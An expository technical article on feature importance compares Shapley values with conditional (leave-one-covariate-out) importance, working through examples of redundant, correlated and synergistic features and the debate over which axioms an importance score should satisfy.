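# Shapley Feature Attributions and the Conditional Importance of Redundant Features

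## What do a Shapley value and a conditional importance measure?

A feature is a measured input that a model uses to predict an outcome, such as a patient's age when the outcome is blood pressure. A feature importance score is a number that measures how much a feature matters to the prediction. Many such scores exist because "matters" can mean several things. The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, is the average of what a feature adds over all the orders in which the features could enter the model. Conditional importance is what a feature adds when it enters last, after all the others. The two scores are equal when the features are independent and their effects simply add up, but they differ when features carry the same information.

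Suppose a data table has two identical columns, either of which predicts the outcome perfectly, and the outcome has variance 1. Let $V(S)$ be the variance of the outcome that the best predictor can explain using only the columns in the set $S$. With no columns, the best prediction is always the average, so $V$ is 0. Column 1 alone gives 1, column 2 alone gives 1, and both together give 1, because the second column adds no information.

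A column's Shapley value is the average of what it adds to $V$ over the two orders in which the columns can enter. Whichever column enters first adds 1 and the other adds 0, so each has a Shapley value of ½. A column's conditional importance is the drop in $V$ from removing it while keeping the other. Removing either column leaves $V$ at 1, so each has a conditional importance of 0, even though together they explain everything there is to explain.

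These figures are correct, and unlimited data would not change them, but they are easy to misread. Either column can be deleted without reducing accuracy, but deleting both removes all predictive power. An analyst would therefore be wrong to conclude from the zeros that neither column matters, or from the halves that half the accuracy depends on each column.

### Value functions and contributions

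Number the features 1 to $p$, call the outcome $Y$, and write $X_S$ for the features in a set $S$. A value function $V$ gives every set of features a worth. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen (2026), in *Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models*, define it as the drop in prediction error from the best constant guess to the best predictor that uses $X_S$. With squared error the best predictor is the conditional mean $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]$, and the drop equals the variance of that mean:

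$$V(S) = \mathrm{Var}(Y) - \mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S])^2\big] = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S]\big).$$

Dividing $V$ by $\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ gives the $R^2$ of regression for an ideal predictor and an infinite sample. Adding a feature to the set never lowers $V$, because the ideal predictor need not use it.

The contribution of feature $j$ to a set $S$ is $V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S)$, the amount that $j$ adds once the features in $S$ are present. A contribution is never negative when the value function is explained variance. A feature's stand-alone importance is its contribution to the empty set, which is $V(\{j\})$. Its conditional importance is its contribution to the set of all the other features. A feature is redundant when its conditional importance is zero. This definition applies to one feature at a time, so each column in the example is redundant even though the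 pair is not.

Terminology varies across publications, which can be confusing. In game theory, every contribution is called a "marginal contribution", while Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use "marginal importance" only for stand-alone importance. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, call every contribution a conditional importance, whatever the set $S$ is.

### The average over orderings

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of cooperation among the players of a game. He later described it, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The random formation is easiest to picture as an ordering. Line the features up in a random order $\pi$, let $P(\pi, j)$ be the set of features ahead of $j$, and record what $j$ adds to that set. The Shapley value is the mean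 over all $p!$ orderings:

$$\phi_j = \frac{1}{p!} \sum_{\pi} \big[ V(P(\pi,j) \cup \{j\}) - V(P(\pi,j)) \big].$$

Many orderings put the same set ahead of $j$, and it saves work to collect them. Take a particular set $S$ with $s$ members. The members of $S$ can stand in $s!$ different orders ahead of $j$, and the remaining $p-s-1$ features can stand in $(p-s-1)!$ orders behind it. The chance that exactly $S$ precedes $j$ is the product of these two numbers divided by $p!$, which gives the second form of the same quantity:

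$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{s!\,(p-s-1)!}{p!} \big[ V(S \cup \{j\}) - V(S) \big].$$

The weight also equals $\frac{1}{p}$ divided by the number of size-$s$ subsets of the other $p-1$ features, because feature $j$ is equally likely to take any of the $p$ places in the line and, given its place, every possible set of predecessors is equally likely. With three features, the weights are ⅓ for the empty set, ⅙ for each single predecessor and ⅓ for the other two together.

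Narahari (2012), in *The Shapley Value*, works through a small game with these weights. Three people can obtain 300 dollars if person 1 teams up with at least one of the others, and nothing otherwise. Person 2 adds 300 only when arriving after person 1 and before person 3. This happens in one of the six orderings, so person 2's value is 300/6 = 50, and person 3's is the same. Person 1 adds 300 when joining person 2, person 3 or both, and gets 50 + 50 + 100 = 200. When arriving last, person 1 adds 300, while person 2 or person 3 adds 0.

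Features can form nearly the same game. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen consider an outcome $Y$ equal to $ZW$ plus noise, where $Z$ and $W$ are independent standard normal features. A third feature, $Q$, is an imperfect copy of $Z$, with correlation $\rho$. The noise can't be predicted, so the explainable variance is the variance of $ZW$, which is 1. No single feature helps predict $Y$, because the sign of $Z$ is useless without the sign of $W$. $Z$ and $W$ together explain all of this explainable variance, and $Q$ and $W$ together explain $\rho^2$ of it. For $\rho^2 = 0.6$, the three scores are as follows.

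| Feature | Stand-alone importance | Conditional importance | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z$ | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $W$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $Q$ | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 0 | 1.4 | 1 |

As $Q$ becomes a perfect copy of $Z$, the Shapley values approach ⅔ for $W$ and ⅙ for each copy, the same proportions as in the 300-dollar game. The conditional importance of $Z$ falls to zero. As the bottom row shows, only the Shapley values sum to the variance that the features jointly explain. The conditional importances sum to 1.4 here and to 0 for the identical columns, so they can't be read as shares of a total.

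### The axioms behind the average

Shapley derived the average from axioms, which are conditions that a division of the proceeds should meet. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, list four. Efficiency requires the scores to sum to the worth of the full set. The Shapley value satisfies it because the successive contributions along any one ordering add up to that worth. Symmetry gives the same score to two features that add the same amount to every set they could join. The dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set. Being a dummy is a far stricter condition than being redundant, which concerns a single set, and neither of the identical columns is a dummy. Linearity requires that if one value function is the sum of two others, each feature's score is the sum of its scores under those two.

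The Shapley value is the only score that meets all four axioms. Narahari, who combines efficiency and dummy into one axiom, gives the proof. It starts with games in which a set is worth 1 if it contains every member of some group $D$ and 0 otherwise. Those outside $D$ are dummies and get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so they get equal scores, and by efficiency each score is 1 divided by the size of $D$. Every value function is a sum of multiples of these games, one for each group, so linearity fixes its scores too.

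For the identical columns, the sum is a game that requires column 1, plus a game that requires column 2, minus a game that requires both. The subtraction removes the double counting when both columns are present. Column 1 gets 1 from the first game, 0 from the second and −½ from the third. The total is ½, the same as before, but this calculation doesn't require averaging over orderings.

Conditional importance treats symmetric features alike, gives dummy features zero and is linear in $V$, so it meets three of the four Shapley axioms. It does not meet efficiency, which requires the scores to sum to a total. The axioms are therefore a reason to prefer the Shapley value only if importance scores need to sum to a total, which Verdinelli and Wasserman doubt.

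### Shapley values as averages of LOCO

In practice nobody knows $V$, and an analyst has to estimate it by fitting models. For conditional importance the standard procedure is leave-one-covariate-out, or LOCO ("covariate" is another word for feature). Lei and colleagues proposed it in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016). One fits a model on part of the data, fits it again on the same rows with feature $j$ deleted, and compares the errors of the two models on fresh data. The paper's original version uses absolute error:

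$$\Delta_j = |Y - \hat\mu_{-j}(X)| - |Y - \hat\mu(X)|,$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the full model and $\hat\mu_{-j}$ the one without feature $j$.

One of the paper's demonstrations has 200 observations and 500 features, of which only five influence the outcome. The lasso, a form of linear regression that sets most coefficients to zero, kept 17 features on the first half of the data, including all five real ones. The researchers then dropped each of the 17 in turn, refitted, and computed confidence intervals for the median increase in error on the second half. The intervals for the five real features were well above zero, and those for the other twelve were around zero. This is good evidence that LOCO can distinguish real features from noise, but it doesn't show how LOCO treats redundant features, because the researchers generated all 500 features independently.

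With squared error in place of absolute error and ideal predictors in place of fitted ones, the LOCO quantity is exactly the conditional importance defined above. LOCO can also be applied to a submodel that contains only $j$ and the features in $S$. The increase in squared error from dropping $j$ is then the contribution of $j$ to $S$. The Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of LOCO values over all submodels, as Verdinelli and Wasserman point out. (They write $V$ for the prediction error, which falls as features are added, so their contributions have the opposite sign to those measured by explained variance.)

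LOCO measures a feature's contribution to the full model, and that contribution gets a weight of $1/p$ in the average. With two features the weight is one half, so each of the identical columns scores halfway between its stand-alone importance of 1 and its conditional importance of 0. With twenty features the weight is 5 percent. Another 5 percent goes to the stand-alone importance, and the remaining 90 percent goes to sets of intermediate size, most of which no one would use as a model. LOCO also requires much less computation. With twenty features it takes 21 fits, while computing the exact Shapley value by refitting requires $V$ for each of about a million sets.

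### One prediction or a whole dataset

Everything so far concerns global importance, the role of a feature across a whole population. Most people who use machine learning first encounter Shapley values in a local version, which divides a single prediction among the features. Its best-known form is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. The paper also describes an older method that applies the Shapley formula to linear regression with correlated predictors, retraining the model on every subset of the features.

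SHAP keeps the averaging and changes the value function. Given a model $f$ and an input, the value of a set $S$ is the expected output of $f$ when only the features in $S$ are known. This is the model's average output when no features are known and its actual prediction when all are known, and the SHAP values sum to the difference. How to fill in the features outside $S$ is a modelling choice, often the most consequential one in a Shapley attribution according to Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. Lundberg and Lee also extended the uniqueness result to this setting. Among explanations that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only the Shapley values match the prediction exactly, give zero to features missing from the input, and never lower a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature's contributions stay the same or grow.

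Local scores behave differently from global ones, and a local score of zero does not mean that the model ignores the feature. Lundberg and Lee show that in a linear model with independent features, a feature's score is its coefficient times the difference between its value and the average. Suppose a model's predicted blood pressure rises by half a unit per year of age, and the average patient is 50. Age then scores +10 for a patient of 70, −10 for a patient of 30, and 0 for a patient of 50, although the model uses the same coefficient for age in all three cases.

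Analysts commonly turn local scores into a global ranking by averaging the absolute SHAP values over a dataset, as Zheng and Raskutti note in their review of feature selection methods. This average is in units of the prediction, whereas the Shapley value of explained variance is in squared units of the outcome, so the two can rank features differently. LOCO also has a local form, in which Lei and colleagues construct an interval for $\Delta_j$ at each data point. In one of their simulations, the intervals rise above zero just where the feature affects the outcome.

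### The population or a fitted model

Verdinelli and Wasserman also distinguish a feature's importance in the population, which is a property of the process that generates the data, from its importance in one estimated function. The two can differ widely when features are redundant. Given the two identical columns, a learning algorithm might return a function that uses only column 1, only column 2, or the mean of both, and all three predict perfectly. Whichever function it returns, the population Shapley values are ½ and ½, and the population conditional importances are 0 and 0.

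Shuffling column 1 across the rows, without changing the function, raises the mean squared error from 0 to 2 for the function that uses column 1 and to ½ for the function that averages the two columns. The error stays at 0 for the function that uses column 2. This tests reliance, which is how a given function uses its inputs. Deleting column 1 and refitting, as LOCO requires, leaves the error at 0 in all three cases because the learning algorithm can use column 2 instead.

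An estimate can therefore miss the population value for two reasons, which Yasenov and Adams-Cohen call model error and estimation error. Estimation error comes from scoring the fitted models on a limited sample, and a larger sample reduces it. Model error is the gap between the fitted models and the ideal predictors. Linear regression has a large model error in the product example. The outcome $ZW$ is uncorrelated with each of $Z$, $W$ and $Q$, so the best linear fit is flat and LOCO returns zero for all three features regardless of sample size, even though the conditional importance of $W$ in the population is 1.

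## Why can a redundant feature have a positive Shapley value?

The Shapley value averages what a feature adds to the model over every order in which the features can enter. A redundant feature adds nothing when it enters last, but it can contribute when it enters before the features that duplicate its information, and each such contribution raises its average. A feature that is useful mainly in combination with another has a Shapley value below its conditional importance.

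### A chain of three features

Zheng and Raskutti use a chain, $X_1 \to X_2 \to X_3 \to Y$, in which each variable is the previous one plus fresh noise:

$$X_2 = X_1 + \gamma, \qquad X_3 = X_2 + \delta, \qquad Y = X_3 + \varepsilon.$$

$X_1$ and the three noise terms are independent and standard normal, so the features have variances 1, 2 and 3. (The paper also gives all three features a variance of 1, which contradicts these equations, but its results are the ones for 1, 2 and 3.)

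An early feature affects $Y$ only through the later ones, so the best prediction from any set is the value of the latest feature in it, and $V$ is the variance of that feature. $V$ is 1 for $X_1$ alone, 2 for $X_2$ with or without $X_1$, and 3 for every set that contains $X_3$. A feature's contribution in an ordering is the increase in $V$ when it enters. The table has one column for each of the six orderings, where "1, 3, 2" means that $X_1$ enters first, $X_3$ second and $X_2$ last.

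| Order of entry | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3, 2 | 2, 1, 3 | 2, 3, 1 | 3, 1, 2 | 3, 2, 1 | Shapley value (mean) | Conditional importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ adds | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/6 | 0 |
| $X_2$ adds | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| $X_3$ adds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 11/6 | 1 |

$X_1$ and $X_2$ are both redundant, yet their Shapley values sum to 7/6, out of 3 units of explained variance. Each gets credit only from orderings in which it enters before $X_3$. $X_2$ adds 2 when it comes first and 1 when it follows $X_1$. $X_1$ adds 1 only when it comes first, because $X_2$ and $X_3$ each already contain its information.

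A quicker way to get the same scores is to split the explained variance into three units, which come from $X_1$, $\gamma$ and $\delta$. $X_1$ carries only the first unit, $X_2$ carries the first two, and $X_3$ carries all three. A set of features explains a unit exactly when it contains at least one carrier, so the carriers are interchangeable and the Shapley value divides the unit equally among them. $X_1$ gets ⅓, $X_2$ gets ⅓ + ½, and $X_3$ gets ⅓ + ½ + 1. A feature's conditional importance counts only the units that no other feature carries.

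The gap grows with the length of the chain. With ten features, the redundant feature $X_9$ gets 1/10 + 1/9 + … + 1/2, or about 1.93, and $X_{10}$, the only feature the predictor needs, gets about 2.93. The nine redundant features together receive 71 percent of the total.

A feature with a Shapley value of zero is redundant. Contributions to explained variance are never negative, so their average is zero only if every one of them is zero, including the contribution the feature makes when it is added after all the others. But a redundant feature can still have a positive Shapley value, because redundancy only guarantees that this last contribution is zero. Its Shapley value is zero only if it is a dummy, meaning that it adds nothing to any set of features.

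The proof depends on the value function. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) consider Shapley values based on a model's expected output when someone intervenes to set the features in $S$. With this value function, a feature's contributions can be negative as well as positive, so they may cancel to zero even if the feature matters. The paper takes this to mean that a zero Shapley value does not prove a feature is unimportant, but it does not claim that such cancellation is common.

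### A correlated pair

In the chain, the redundant features indirectly cause the outcome. A feature can also have a positive Shapley value without causing the outcome at all. For example, let $Y = X_1 + \text{noise}$, and let $X_2$ be a proxy for $X_1$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are jointly normal, each with variance 1, and have correlation $\rho$.

$X_1$ alone explains a variance of 1. The best guess of $X_1$ from $X_2$ is $\rho X_2$, so $X_2$ alone explains $\rho^2$. Both together explain 1. Averaging over the two orderings gives

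$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\rho^2) = 1 - \tfrac{\rho^2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\rho^2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) = \tfrac{\rho^2}{2},$$

which are the values that Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, report. The conditional importances are $1-\rho^2$ and 0. At $\rho = 0.9$, the Shapley values are 0.595 and 0.405, and the conditional importances are 0.19 and 0.

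Each feature's Shapley value exceeds its conditional importance by 0.405, half of the $\rho^2 = 0.81$ that either feature could explain. Conditional importance leaves that shared part out of both scores, so $X_1$ gets only 0.19 even though $Y$ is just $X_1$ plus noise. Verdinelli and Wasserman show that in a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is its squared coefficient times the part of its variance that the other features cannot predict. The coefficient of $X_1$ is 1 whatever the correlation, but at $\rho = 0.9$ the proxy predicts 81 percent of the variance of $X_1$.

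As $\rho$ rises from 0 to 1, the Shapley value of $X_1$ falls from 1 to ½ and that of the proxy rises from 0 to ½. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) finds the same pattern in a linear model with three normal inputs, two of them correlated. As the correlation gets stronger, the score of one correlated input rises and that of the other falls until they are equal.

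A redundant proxy can outrank features that no other feature can replace. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) gives an example with $Y = X_1 + 6X_2 + 4X_3$ and a fourth input, $X_4$, that is absent from the formula but has correlation $\rho$ with $X_2$. All four inputs have variance 1, and the other pairs are independent. The paper scores each input by how well it helps predict whether $Y$ exceeds 16, and the score of $X_4$ increases as $\rho$ approaches 1 or −1.

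With explained variance as the value function, $X_4$ adds $36\rho^2$ if it enters before $X_2$ and nothing if it enters after, so its Shapley value is $18\rho^2$. $X_1$ scores 1 and $X_3$ scores 16 on either measure. $X_4$ therefore ranks above $X_1$ when $|\rho|$ exceeds 0.24, and above $X_3$ when it exceeds 0.94. An analyst who deleted features from the bottom of this ranking would delete $X_1$ first and lose accuracy, whereas deleting $X_4$ would lose none. Zheng and Raskutti address this problem by using a feature's minimum contribution instead of its average. Whether it is a mistake to credit a proxy depends on what the score is used for.

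### When the Shapley value is the lower score

Raskutti and colleagues use exclusive-or to show that a feature can be uninformative alone but informative with another feature. Two fair coins are tossed independently, and $Y$ is +1 if they land differently and −1 if they land the same, so $Y$ has variance 1. One coin alone gives no information about $Y$, since the other is equally likely to match it or not, but the two together determine $Y$. The first coin to enter adds 0 and the second adds 1, so each has a Shapley value of ½ and a conditional importance of 1.

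The two identical columns also had Shapley values of ½ and ½, but conditional importances of 0. An analyst who sees only the Shapley values therefore cannot tell whether either feature could be dropped without losing predictive power. The same problem occurs with more features. If $Y$ depends on whether the number of heads among $p$ coins is odd or even, each coin has a Shapley value of $1/p$ and a conditional importance of 1. Each of $p$ identical columns that predict $Y$ perfectly also has a Shapley value of $1/p$, but a conditional importance of 0.

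Exclusive-or involves an interaction, meaning that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. A suppressor produces the same kind of gap without one. Suppose a scale shows $X_k$, the weight of a person and their clothes together. $Y$ is the person's weight $U$, which nobody records directly, and $X_j$ is the weight of the clothes:

$$X_k = X_j + U, \qquad Y = U.$$

We take the clothes' weight $X_j$ and the person's weight $U$, each measured from its average, to be independent normal variables with variance 1. The clothes' weight alone doesn't help predict $U$, so $V(\{j\}) = 0$. The scale reading has variance 2, half of it from the person, so the best guess of $U$ is half the reading, which explains a variance of ½. With both measurements, subtracting the clothes' weight from the reading gives $U$ exactly, so $V$ is 1.

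$X_j$ therefore adds 0 when it enters first and ½ when it enters second. Its stand-alone importance is 0, its Shapley value is ¼ and its conditional importance is ½. For the scale reading, these values are ½, ¾ and 1. The formula $Y = X_k - X_j$ has no interaction term. The clothes are useful because they are correlated with the reading but have the opposite effect on the prediction.

*Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution* (König, Günther and von Luxburg, 2024) gives an example with exam results. Doing the homework adds 4 points and attending a review session adds 2. Half the students do the homework and half attend the session, but only a quarter of those who did the homework attend, compared with three quarters of those who did not. Attenders and non-attenders therefore both average 3 points, so attendance alone explains none of the variance in scores. Once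 homework is known, attendance explains 0.75 of the total variance of 3, which is its conditional importance. Its Shapley value is the average of 0 and 0.75, or 0.375.

### Overlap and synergy

In each pair the direction of the gap depends on whether the two features explain less together than the sum of what they explain apart, or more. König and colleagues call the difference the cooperative impact:

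$$\Psi = V(\{1,2\}) - V(\{1\}) - V(\{2\}).$$

Overlap means that $\Psi$ is negative, and synergy that it is positive. What feature 1 adds after feature 2 is $V(\{1\}) + \Psi$, which is its conditional importance. Its Shapley value is the average of this and $V(\{1\})$, or $V(\{1\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Psi$. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{Shapley value} - \text{conditional importance} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\Psi.$$

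A feature's Shapley value is higher than its conditional importance when the two features overlap, and lower when they have synergy. The gap is the same for both features. $\Psi$ is $-\rho^2$ in the correlated pair, 1 in the exclusive-or example, and ½ in the suppressor example.

König and colleagues also trace $\Psi$ to its causes. They first find the best predictor of the form $g_1(X_1) + g_2(X_2)$, in which the effects of the features simply add up. Whatever the ideal predictor contains beyond this is the pure interaction, $h$. The cooperative impact is then

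$$\Psi = \mathrm{Var}(h) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_1 \mid X_2]) - \mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[g_2 \mid X_1]) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(g_1, g_2).$$

An interaction always moves the sum toward synergy. The two middle terms measure how well each feature predicts the other's effect, and they always move the sum toward overlap. The covariance can move it either way. For the suppressor, $g_k$ is $X_k$ and $g_j$ is $-X_j$, so the terms are $0 - \tfrac{1}{2} - 1 + 2 = \tfrac{1}{2}$, and the negative covariance outweighs the rest. Correlated features therefore don't always overlap, and can be synergistic if they rise together but affect the outcome in opposite directions. *Assessing high-order effects in feature importance via predictability decomposition* (2024) likewise uses "synergy" for gains from both dependence and interaction.

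Both patterns occur in real data. König and colleagues predicted the quality ratings of 6,496 wines from ten chemical measurements. Citric acidity was among the best predictors on its own, but its LOCO score was close to zero because other measurements, particularly volatile acidity, carried much the same information. Residual sugar had a high LOCO score but almost no correlation with quality (−0.03). Sugar makes wine denser, and denser wines got lower ratings. Among wines of similar density, the correlation rose to 0.17 on average.

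They also estimated Shapley values for the wines, using 100 random orderings. Citric acidity still scored fairly low, which fits the theory. Overlap guarantees that a feature's Shapley value is above its conditional importance, but the value can still be small, because a feature that shares its information with several others seldom comes before all of them in an ordering.

Equal scores do not rule out cooperation either. In another of their examples, $Y = X_1 + X_2 + \sqrt{6}\,X_1X_2$ and the features are standard normal with correlation 0.5. The interaction adds 26 percent of the variance of $Y$ to $\Psi$, and the dependence subtracts the same amount. Each feature explains half the variance alone and adds half when it enters last, so its Shapley value is also one half. Two independent features with equal, purely additive effects have the same $V$ for every set, up to scale, so no score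 computed from $V$ can distinguish the two cases.

### More than two features

With more features, the contribution of $j$ depends on which features are already present. The Shapley value exceeds conditional importance whenever the average contribution of $j$ exceeds its contribution when added last. If the contributions of $j$ never grow as more features join the set, as in the chain, the last contribution is the smallest, so the Shapley value is at least as large as conditional importance. If they never shrink, as with the $p$ coins, the Shapley value is at most as large.

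When features are independent, their contributions never shrink. Owen and Prieur show this by dividing the explained variance into components, one for each group of features. A group's component is the variance explained only by the joint effect of all its members, so a set of features accounts for that component only if it contains the whole group. The Shapley value divides each component equally among the group's members. Conditional importance gives every member the full component, while stand-alone importance counts only the components of single features. The Shapley value therefore lies between the two.

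It follows that a redundant feature must have a Shapley value of zero when all the features are independent. A redundant feature can therefore have a positive Shapley value only if some of the features are dependent. However, a Shapley value below conditional importance does not prove that features interact, as the suppressor shows.

Overlap and synergy can also affect the same feature, as in the earlier product example from Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, where $Y$ is $ZW$ plus noise and $Q$ is a proxy for $Z$ with correlation $\rho$. A set explains 1 if it contains $W$ and $Z$, $\rho^2$ if it contains $W$ and $Q$ but not $Z$, and 0 otherwise. The contributions for any $\rho$ are as follows.

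| Order of entry | $Z$ adds | $W$ adds | $Q$ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $Z, W, Q$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Z, Q, W$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $W, Z, Q$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $W, Q, Z$ | $1-\rho^2$ | 0 | $\rho^2$ |
| $Q, Z, W$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $Q, W, Z$ | $1-\rho^2$ | $\rho^2$ | 0 |
| Shapley value (mean) | $\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{\rho^2}{3}$ | $\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\rho^2}{6}$ | $\tfrac{\rho^2}{6}$ |
| Conditional importance | $1-\rho^2$ | 1 | 0 |

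$Q$ is redundant, yet its Shapley value is $\rho^2/6$. This value comes entirely from the one ordering in which $Q$ is added after $W$ but before $Z$. $Q$ also has zero importance on its own, so testing it alone and testing it last would both show no contribution. $Q$ contributes only through synergy with $W$, and its overlap with $Z$ removes that contribution once $Z$ is present.

Whether the Shapley value of $Z$ is above or below its conditional importance depends on how good the proxy is. Synergy with $W$ lowers the Shapley value relative to conditional importance, and overlap with $Q$ raises it. At $\rho^2 = 0.75$ both scores are ¼. The Shapley value is the lower score with a weaker proxy and the higher score with a stronger one. At $\rho^2 = 0.9$, for example, it is 0.2, while conditional importance is 0.1. With three or more features, the sign of the difference therefore shows only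 which of the two effects is stronger.

Measuring the effects separately requires a choice of reference point. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) defines a feature's redundancy as its stand-alone contribution minus its smallest contribution to any set, and its synergy as its largest contribution minus its stand-alone contribution. This works as expected in the chain, where $X_2$ has a redundancy of 2 and a synergy of 0. In the product example, $Q$ contributes 0 alone, 0 at the least and $\rho^2$ at the most, so its redundancy is 0 and its synergy is $\rho^2$, although $Z$ can replace it completely. The definition compares every contribution with the stand-alone contribution, so it misses overlap in information that becomes useful only after another feature has entered.

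## Should redundant features share credit equally?

If a table consists of $d$ copies of one column, any scoring method that satisfies the symmetry and efficiency axioms gives each copy $1/d$ of the explained variance, because symmetry makes the scores equal and efficiency makes them sum to the explained variance.

A copy's score therefore depends on how many columns record the same quantity. Suppose A and B are thermometers in the same room that always agree, and either one perfectly predicts an outcome with variance 1. Each gets a score of ½. Adding a second copy of thermometer A's column to the table provides no new information, but each of the three interchangeable columns now gets ⅓, so thermometer A's two columns together get ⅔ of the credit.

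Copying A does not always increase its share. In each row below, A and B start with ½ each, and the last two columns show the combined score of all the copies of A.

| How A and B predict the outcome | A in one column | A in two columns | A in $m$ columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | ½ | ⅔ | $m/(m+1)$ |
| Each explains a separate half | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Both are needed (exclusive-or) | ½ | ⅓ | $1/(m+1)$ |

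In the first row, all $m+1$ columns are interchangeable. In the second, A and B are independent and their effects add up, so the copies of A divide A's half. In the third, B adds 1 whenever at least one copy of A has entered before it, which happens in a fraction $m/(m+1)$ of the orderings, and the copies of A share the remaining credit. Adding up the copies' scores to undo the duplication recovers A's original score only in the second row.

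Duplicates can also reverse a ranking. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) shows this with three independent fair coins. The outcome is 1 if the first coin lands heads and so does at least one of the other two. The value function measures how much information, in bits, a set of features gives about the outcome. The first coin has a Shapley value of 0.65, and the other two have 0.15 each. When three copies of the first coin are added as features, each of its four columns gets 0.15, while the other two coins rise to 0.18 and become the top-ranked features. The four columns still hold about 0.59 between them, so the first coin drops down the ranking mostly because its credit is split four ways. The paper raises this as a problem for a scientist who suspects that a certain mechanism causes a disease and so measures many proteins related to it, because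 each protein appears less important as more of them are measured.

### Four linear cases

Verdinelli and Wasserman compare the two scores in a linear model where $X_1$ is the feature of interest:

$$Y = \beta X_1 + \gamma X_2 + \dots + \gamma X_d + \text{noise}.$$

Every feature has variance 1. Either only $X_1$ has an effect ($\gamma = 0$) or every feature except $X_1$ does ($\beta = 0$). The features are either independent or identical.

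| Case | Features | Features with an effect | Conditional importance of $X_1$ | Shapley value of $X_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Independent | Only $X_1$ | $\beta^2$ | $\beta^2$ |
| 2 | Identical | Only $X_1$ | 0 | $\beta^2/d$ |
| 3 | Independent | All but $X_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Identical | All but $X_1$ | 0 | $\gamma^2(d-1)^2/d$ |

The last entry follows from efficiency and symmetry. When all the columns are identical, the $d-1$ terms add up to $\gamma(d-1)X_1$, which has variance $\gamma^2(d-1)^2$, and this is split equally among the $d$ columns. With ten features, $X_1$ gets $8.1\gamma^2$ out of $81\gamma^2$. The preprint prints $\gamma^2d^2$ instead, or $100\gamma^2$, which is more than all ten features explain together. The paper derives a general formula for this model with $d$ other features rather than $d-1$, and in case 4 that formula gives $\gamma^2d^2/(d+1)$. The printed value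 is probably missing the divisor $d+1$. The correction doesn't change the paper's point, because the Shapley value of $X_1$ still grows with the number of features even though its coefficient is zero.

Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both scores can mislead. In case 2 they make $X_1$ look unimportant when it is the only feature with an effect, and in case 4 the Shapley value gives credit to a feature with no effect. But the two cases can produce the same data. If $\beta = \gamma(d-1)$, the outcome is the same multiple of the same column plus the same noise, so no score computed from the data could give $X_1$ the value $\beta^2$ in case 2 and zero in case 4. Only an experiment that changed one column at a time could distinguish the two cases.

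Verdinelli and Wasserman accept much of this. They think a feature's importance cannot be estimated when it is perfectly correlated with the others, and their earlier paper, *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (2021), calls estimating it "an impossible inferential task". They object that LOCO and the Shapley value return a definite number anyway. This objection is stronger for near-copies, where the data do determine the coefficients but both scores stay close to those in the table.

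### The dispute over the axioms

If sharing follows from the axioms, anyone who objects to it has to reject an axiom. Verdinelli and Wasserman reject efficiency because they see no reason why importance should add up, particularly when features interact. They also object that the axioms refer to every submodel, although most submodels predict badly. As a proof of concept, they reweight the Shapley average to favour submodels that predict well and whose features are nearly independent of the feature being scored.

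They also ask what a Shapley value of 7.2 means, and whether a feature with ten times the score of another is ten times as important. They find LOCO easier to interpret, because it is a single increase in prediction error. The ratio between two Shapley values is hard to defend as a measure of relative importance. In the example with three coins, the first coin scored more than four times as high as the second, but after it was copied, each of its columns scored lower than the second coin.

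In place of Shapley's axioms they propose three of their own:

- **Functional dependence:** a feature scores zero if and only if the ideal predictor, given all the features, does not depend on it.
- **Freedom from correlation:** a feature's score must not change when only its dependence on the other features changes.
- **Linear agreement:** in a linear model, the score is the squared coefficient.

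In the previous section's example, where $Y$ is $X_1$ plus noise and $X_2$ is a correlated proxy, these axioms give $X_1$ a score of 1 and $X_2$ a score of 0 unless the two are perfectly correlated. Verdinelli and Wasserman call linear agreement debatable. They also call correcting for correlation a "Faustian bargain", because the corrected scores depend on predictions for combinations of feature values that rarely occur in the data.

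Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) dispute the second of these axioms in *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*. In predicting house prices, the number of rooms and the floor area carry much the same information. Someone who wants to know what each feature uniquely contributes should give both lower scores because they overlap, but someone interested in predictive usefulness might not. Whether the effect of correlation is a distortion therefore depends on what the score is for.

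They propose a single "minimal axiom" of their own, under which a feature scores zero exactly when it is independent of the outcome given all the other features. The Shapley value violates it, because it gives credit to proxies.

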